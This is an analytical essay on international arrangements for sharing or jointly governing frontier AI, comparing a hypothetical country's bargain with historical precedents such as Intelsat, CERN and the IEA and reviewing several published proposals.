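Meridia, an invented country, has a frontier developer whose models are about two years behind the best. These models bring the country $4 billion a year after costs. The United States offers Meridia's hospitals, banks and companies guaranteed access to the leading American models if Meridia stops frontier training. That access is worth $7 billion a year, so Meridia gains a net $3 billion a year for as long as the access lasts.

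If the access ends, Meridia needs four years to rebuild its own programme. During that time it uses free models worth $2 billion a year to it and spends $4 billion a year on rebuilding. This leaves it $6 billion a year worse off than if it had never accepted, or $24 billion over the four years. Ignoring interest, the access has to last eight years, or two American presidential terms, for Meridia to break even.

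A contract with an American developer wouldn't guarantee another country its share of the benefits, because the US government can order the developer to stop providing them. A treaty would be stronger, but the US would insist on a security exception. The US would have some reason to keep its word, since other countries considering the same bargain would be watching, but that restrains a government less when it thinks it is facing an emergency.

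Meridia could also threaten to resume training. North Korea shows how this can work. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. It kept its old reactor, along with about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal. The new reactors fell years behind schedule. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea restarted the old reactor within months and tested a bomb in 2006. Ukraine, by contrast, gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and it couldn't take them back when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, but giving up the warheads still left it with less to bargain with.

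Meridia's position would start out like North Korea's and gradually become more like Ukraine's. Its engineers would leave for other jobs, and its chips would soon be out of date. Keeping the engineers and chips ready would preserve the threat, but it would be expensive and make secret training easier.

Free models and Chinese services would make a cut-off less damaging, but they also make the American guarantee less valuable. If the best free models are only three months behind, Washington is offering a three-month advantage, and few countries would give up an industry for that.

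An AI version of the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan could help. A neutral country would run a copy of the latest American model for states that had lost access without breaking their promises. A model from 2019 is no longer useful, unlike reactor fuel stored that year, so the United States would have to deposit each new model and could quietly weaken the guarantee by stopping. A thief who broke into the bank would also get a finished model, whereas the Kazakh uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb with it.

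A simpler option is for the United States to deposit $24 billion with a third party, which would pay it to Meridia if Washington ended access without showing a breach. Arbitrators would have to decide what counted as a breach. The agreement could still allow short suspensions if a model turned out to be unsafe, as long as the previous model stayed available. The deposit is small compared with what American technology companies spend on data centres each year. If Washington refused to risk that money, the likely reason would be that it wanted to stay free to withdraw access. In that case, Meridia would do better to keep training its own models.

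## Jointly owned projects and pooled resources

Meridia would always need another country's permission to use the models it relied on. But if it owned part of the project that made them, it would have a vote on how they were used and a claim on the profits. States can own an asset jointly, such as a laboratory or a satellite, and decide together what to do with it. They can also pool resources, with each state keeping its own and promising to lend or release them under agreed rules.

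The difference matters most when the partners fall out, because a country that leaves a pool takes its resources with it, while one that leaves a joint project may have only a legal claim to assets in another country.

| Arrangement | Who paid | Who voted | Who held the technology | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nobody, since it never started | UN members, with no veto over punishments | The United States | Deadlock by 1948 |
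| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Coal and steel companies, through a levy | A nine-member High Authority, by majority | The companies | Its treaty expired in 2002 |
| CERN, 1954 | Members, in proportion to national income | Members, one vote each | CERN, which publishes its results | Still running |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, roughly in proportion to use | Members, in proportion to their shares | Mostly American companies | Members privatised it in 2001 |
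| International Energy Agency, 1974 | Each member, for its own oil stocks | Members, with extra votes for large oil consumers | Each member | Still running |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to an atomic bomb. Most of the plan came from a report by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who reasoned that inspectors can't easily tell whether a national uranium plant is peaceful. If only the authority may run such plants, any nationally run plant is a breach, just as any missile of a banned type was a breach of the INF Treaty.

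Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working, and no great power could veto punishments. The Soviet Union replied within days that the United States should give up its bombs first and that it would keep its own veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

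Neither plan's order of steps was safe for both sides. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its main advantage before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, with the help of stolen American designs, and he may never have intended to accept any plan. The United States would face the same difficulty if it offered to give China a share in a joint AI project once safeguards were in place, because China would have to stop training while American models kept running.

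### Coal, steel and particle physics

The European Coal and Steel Community left coal mines and steel mills with their owners. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gave the Community's High Authority the power to tax companies' output, fine companies, break up cartels and, in a declared crisis, limit production. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the Community, wanted to make war between France and Germany materially impossible.

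The European Coal and Steel Community gave France and West Germany each something it could not get alone. West Germany escaped the limits that the occupying powers had put on its heavy industry, and France got secure access to German coal. But the community's High Authority was weaker than it looked. When mines could not sell their coal in 1959, it asked for crisis powers and the governments refused. They did not accept compulsory steel quotas until 1980.

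Companies own most AI compute too, so it would be much cheaper for governments to supervise them jointly than to buy them out. But a body like the High Authority for AI would mostly supervise American companies, whereas France and West Germany each had a large steel industry to put under the High Authority.

CERN let European countries share the cost of the best particle accelerators, which by the 1950s were too expensive for any one of them. Belfield points out that AI training clusters are also becoming too expensive for a single country. He also likes the way CERN grew, with members deciding on each new machine after seeing how the last one worked. Even so, he thinks CERN is a poor model for AI. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, so it has few secrets to protect. It has also never had to hurry, and its largest machine took 14 years from approval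 to the first beam.

### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends modelling the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. AGI means AI that can match the best human experts at essentially all economically useful mental work.

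The United States was losing the space race in the early 1960s but led in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. The government also hoped to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries and needed expensive ground stations. In August 1962, Congress created the company COMSAT to build a global system with other countries.

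The United States negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays at the UN. The negotiating parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. If the cost rose, a member could refuse to pay more and accept a smaller share. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Contracts went to the best offer, and the managers tried to spread the work among members only when offers were comparable.

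The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, and a limit on newcomers' shares guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. In return for this control, it agreed to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979. As other countries' use grew, the American share fell to around a fifth by the late 1990s.

In 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies founded Intersputnik as a rival to the Intelsat satellite system. Its founding agreement promised cooperation based on respect for states' sovereignty and independence, and each member had one vote. But it stayed small, because equal votes did little to attract members when most of the world's telephone traffic went through Intelsat.

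Intelsat lost customers to regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1980s and 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's reason for supporting it. Its members turned it into a private company in 2001, and a Luxembourg satellite operator bought it in 2025.

### What the Europeans could block

In 1965, the European members could together block the United States' choice of satellite for the first global system. Most decisions needed a simple majority, which the United States had alone with 60.1 votes. But the choice of satellite was one of fourteen matters that needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 72.6 in all. Even with the 8.5 votes held by Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States would have had only 68.6.

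A united Europe could block the American choice for only sixty days. After that, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the number the three other allies held, so the American choice would pass with their support. The lower margin also applied to the budgets, contracts and launches needed for the early system. On the other ten matters, such as the price members paid to use the satellites, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

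The other members could never pass one of these measures against the United States. Even when the American share was at its minimum of 50.5, a proposal needed 63 votes and the other members together had only 49.5. Members made most decisions unanimously, but the voting rules probably still influenced them, since every member knew how a vote would go if talks failed.

### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill developed the idea into a full plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

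The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stayed out but kept to the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other governments and to companies, which would get profits but no votes.

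The project would hire one or more existing developers to build its models, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes that this monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and that shared control would stop any one country from using AGI to dominate the rest.

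The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. That is an odd choice for a plan built around the chip supply chain, given TSMC's importance to that chain. Taiwan would not have a founder's veto, and it would have good reason to demand a lot in return for its cooperation.

The agreement would be interim, like Intelsat's, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members accepted American control at first because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI made that lead grow, the other members would negotiate from a weaker position than before, so the promise to renegotiate would be worth little.

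### Who could stop a release

Suppose the United States wants to release the weights of a new model, and all eight other founders object. The release counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, so the result depends on who has bought the 23 per cent for sale. The table assumes that only voting shares count towards the total and that the countries with the reserved 10 per cent can vote.

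| Buyers of the 23 per cent | Votes in total | Two-thirds of them | Extra votes the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments only | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Half governments, half companies | 88.5 | 59 | 7 |
| Companies only | 77 | 51.3 | None |

In the last case, the United States can release the weights even if every other member objects. It could also rewrite the treaty, because amendments need the same two-thirds majority. If the project required two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes, the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points from other members.

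MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block the decision, however little they owned. This would give the smaller founders more power than their shares do. But his draft treaty omits this requirement and calls for only two-thirds of the votes.

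They would also need to check which decisions count as major. The draft's list includes the choice of developer, limits on the values the model is trained to follow, deployment, and the release of weights. It doesn't include the start of a larger training run, so the United States could approve one alone with its 52 per cent, as long as the run followed a safety policy that the members had agreed on by a two-thirds majority.

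### Nine keys and one data centre

Votes matter only if the largest partner can't ignore them and take the model. MacAskill therefore wants the nine founders to encrypt and divide the weights so that at least six must agree to unlock them.

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret so that several partners must cooperate to recover it. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each partner gets one point on the line. One partner alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, but any two partners can combine their points to find the line. Using a suitable curve instead of a line raises the number of points needed to six. Because the file itself is enormous, the founders would divide the short key that unlocks it.

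This protects a stored model well, but the chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question, and half of the project's chips would be in the United States. Some processors can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, but this might not stop a government that controlled the building and had plenty of time.

The plan also gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut down the data centres. A government that meant to seize a data centre would presumably disconnect the switch first. Bostrom has suggested a better arrangement, in which the machines run only while they keep receiving signed approval from a set number of countries, so cutting the connection would shut them down. But hackers, or a few angry members, could also turn off a system that hospitals depended on.

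### A project without the United States

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together. The 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The economic case is that training a model costs the same however many people will use it, so ten countries that share a $6.6 billion training run pay $660 million each. They save nothing on running the model, because that cost rises with the number of users.

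| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures assume that past growth rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year will continue, and they may well be too low. Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite Dario Amodei's forecast that a training run will cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026. A developer also runs many experiments and failed attempts for each model it releases.

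The partners would start far behind the United States. In the data the blueprint uses, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about 7 per cent of the American total. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. 500,000 H100s working as a single machine could do 10²⁷ calculations in about two months. If frontier training runs keep doubling in size every six months from GPT-4's level in 2023, they will use close to 10²⁸ calculations by the end of 2027. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so the pooled factories might come fairly close to that scale, but only if they did little else. Splitting one run between distant sites would also slow it. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took about twice as long to train that way.

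The blueprint proposes trying to make up the difference with better methods and better people. The project would rely on new algorithms and on making models reliable enough for hospitals and governments. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers who grew up elsewhere and now work in California, so it shows where a project could recruit but not how many would join.

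The project is meant to keep its partners from depending on American or Chinese models, but they would train their own models on chips designed in the United States, as Abecassis and colleagues admit in their notes. The US government could therefore delay the project whenever it liked, though the Netherlands and other members could threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chipmakers need.

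Free models also weaken the case for paying billions each year, as they weakened Meridia's guarantee, but the blueprint is inconsistent about how far they lag behind the frontier, giving three months in one passage and more than six in another. The members' best reply is that governments are likely to restrict these models as they become more dangerous, so they may not stay free. The blueprint also argues that even a project that never reached the frontier would leave its members with trained staff, data and computing centres.

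The plan could both help and hinder AI safety. A careful public project could show that good safety practice is affordable and attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private developers. But it would also add one more developer that any later agreement to slow down would have to include.

### An American project with junior partners

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin built the F-35 for the US government with subcontractors in allied countries. The allies joined in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and more influence.

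The AI partnership would begin with an order for the next generation of chips, because developers would already have bought the current one. It would then train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, the members would decide on a bigger cluster every year or two, as CERN did with its accelerators. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, so that private projects gradually merged into it without a ban. Finally, the partnership would negotiate with rivals such as China. A joint project would have to tell its members about each training run, and it could give a rival some of the same records as reassurance.

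Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The computers would be on American soil, guarded by Americans. Allies could complain or leave, but they would have no formal vote. He thinks this is the most Washington would accept, and he may be right.

Turkey's experience shows how little protection a junior partner has. It joined the F-35 programme in 2002, invested about $1.4 billion, and its companies made parts of the aircraft. In 2019 it accepted delivery of a Russian air defence system, which the Americans feared would expose the F-35's secrets. Washington expelled Turkey from the programme and kept the aircraft Turkey had ordered. The Americans had a serious reason, but an ally in an AI partnership would likewise depend on Washington's judgement of which reasons were serious enough to expel it.

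### Shares in private companies

Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, needs no new international organisation. Private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. In one version there is a single company, and no country may own more than, say, 20 per cent of it. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve these high-vote shares for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it or push out foreign owners.

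The main attraction is that stock markets and property law already exist. Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they owned the whole project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The coefficient is 0.89 for the world's wealth and probably a little over 0.9 for shares. By this measure, even the very unequal stock market would spread ownership more widely than a nationalised project. The gap is small, though, and most people in poor countries would own nothing either way.

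Shares give their owners money and votes at company meetings, but much less than control over the technology. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, no shareholder could have overruled the order. Foreign shareholders would have lost access to the product, though they would have kept their claim to the profits. Shareholders also gain when a company moves quickly, so wide ownership could give more people in more countries a reason to oppose safety rules.

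Bostrom accepts that investment alone would not persuade a rival such as China to give up its own projects. He presents the model as a temporary arrangement and compares it with what governments might realistically do instead. By that standard it has some merit, because a Saudi or Norwegian state fund with a large stake in an American developer has slightly less reason to want that developer to fail.

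### Would the leader share what it already has?

Intelsat is the best evidence that a leading country might share its technology. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it offered to share them before any ally had asked. Without partners, an American system could not have connected the United States to other countries. Forethought explains that the United States still needed those countries to provide or permit ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies.

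The United States shared ownership of Intelsat but kept control of the rockets that launched satellites. In the early 1970s France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, *Symphonie*, and asked the Americans to launch it. Washington agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially, because commercial use would have taken business from Intelsat. The Europeans then developed their own rocket, Ariane. An American government might similarly share ownership of an AI model while keeping control of the chips.

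MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to share AGI. Partners would pay part of the cost, guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, and provide talented staff. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by 2030, as he thinks possible, the eight smaller founders would save the United States $150 billion. However, American companies have so far raised the money they needed from investors without giving any government a veto. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also already sell the United States the supplies it needs.

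So the allies might have to make threats, such as cutting off supplies, closing their markets or starting a rival project. MacAskill thinks such threats would become believable if governments expected AGI soon, because countries outside the project would fear losing all their power. He is right that fear would make allies bolder, but expecting AGI soon would also make American leaders keener to keep it for themselves. They are most likely to share during a period, possibly a short one, when AI looks too expensive to build alone but not yet powerful enough to decide everything.

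### Can many partners keep a secret?

The Manhattan Project had only two junior partners, Britain and Canada, and it leaked badly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Americans also spied for the Soviet Union, so excluding the allies would not have kept the project secret.

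Each partner that holds a full copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. As a rough calculation, suppose each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and that the chances are independent. Over five years, the chance of a theft is about 10 per cent with one holder and about 60 per cent with nine. If the nine hold only parts of the key, a thief has to steal from six of them, which is far harder. The risk therefore depends on the number of places that run the model, and a project could have many owners but only a few such places.

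Dividing a key would not stop researchers from carrying ideas out in their heads. Belfield would have staff work under intelligence-agency rules, with background checks, travel limits and no personal phones. He admits that this could slow research and drive good people away. It could also clash with the blueprint's aim of attracting scientists through openness.

However, a joint project with military-grade protection could easily be safer than several competing companies without it. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI security from level 1 to level 5, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs.

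### Could a project start in time?

Intelsat moved unusually quickly. The interim agreement came two years after the American law, and the first satellite launched eight months later. If the compute used in frontier training doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years and about 40-fold in two years and eight months. Even at Intelsat's pace, a project that ordered its machines when the talks began would finish with a cluster much too small to compete.

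The plans deal with this in different ways. Belfield would order chips that don't exist yet, and the blueprint tells its members to hurry. MacAskill would ban private competition. On the trend from GPT-4, frontier training passed his 10²⁷ threshold at some point in 2026, so the ban would stop work that several of the world's most valuable companies are already doing. The project would hire some of these companies, but the others would have good reason to fight the ban in court and in Congress.

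AT&T had its own plans for a satellite system when Congress gave the job to COMSAT. But AT&T had few satellites to lose, and it became COMSAT's largest shareholder. Today's frontier developers have more to lose because they already have models, customers and data centres. A joint project would probably have to offer their investors a share too, and Bostrom's approach and MacAskill's could overlap on this point.

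One possible advantage of waiting is that a serious accident might suddenly make governments willing to try what they now reject. MacAskill says he wrote his draft partly for that situation. Having a text ready could save months, but a joint project would still need data centres. The quickest approach would be to take over existing clusters, which would require the owners' consent or emergency powers.

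### Lending compute like oil

Pooling avoids most of these problems because nobody has to give anything up permanently. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments founded in 1974, a year after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Members that import oil must keep stocks equal to 90 days of net imports.

The agreement also requires members to share oil in an emergency. If one member loses more than 7 per cent of its normal oil supply, it absorbs the first 7 per cent by using less, and the others share the rest of the loss. So a country that normally uses 100 barrels a day and loses 20 must cut its use by 7, and the other members supply the remaining 13. A wider sharing plan starts if the whole group loses 7 per cent. In either case, sharing starts automatically unless a large majority votes to stop it, much as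 WTO panels go ahead unless every member objects.

The group never used this sharing system in its first fifty years. Sweden asked for it in 1979, during the Iranian revolution, but didn't get it. Members found it easier to release oil from their own stocks together, which they did five times between 1991 and 2022. Extra oil on the market lowers the price for everyone, so governments don't have to decide how to divide it.

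Unlike oil, compute can't be stored. An hour that a chip spends idle is lost, and stockpiled chips soon become outdated. But governments could borrow chips that are doing less urgent work. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so they can pause a run for a week, lend the chips and then resume. Cloud companies already sell cheap capacity that they can take back at a few minutes' notice, and a government could pay for the right to use some of it in an emergency. The lender could also end the loan at any moment, which it can't do with a shipment of oil.

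The pool's trigger would have to use the previous month as its baseline. The IEA compares current supply with the past year's consumption. If a country's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and an attack then destroys half of it, the country still has 1.65 times as much as a year earlier, so a trigger like the IEA's would not go off.

Borrowed chips would be of little use for training a frontier model. A loan of 7 per cent of the 79,000 H100s counted in the blueprint would provide about 5,500 chips, which would need well over a year for one large training run. The count misses most of the world's compute, so the real pool would be several times larger, but no government would lend its machines for that long. The loan could instead keep a hospital system or a bank's fraud checks running for a few weeks.

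The borrower would also need a model to run. During the suspension of June 2026, spare chips would have helped only users who were ready to switch to an open model. In a worldwide cyberattack, every member might want its own compute at once, and the companies that own the machines would have contracts with other customers. Members would need laws that let them interrupt those contracts, and hospitals would have to agree in advance to process patients' records abroad. Governments could test how much of this works by moving one hospital network to a neighbour's data centre for a weekend.
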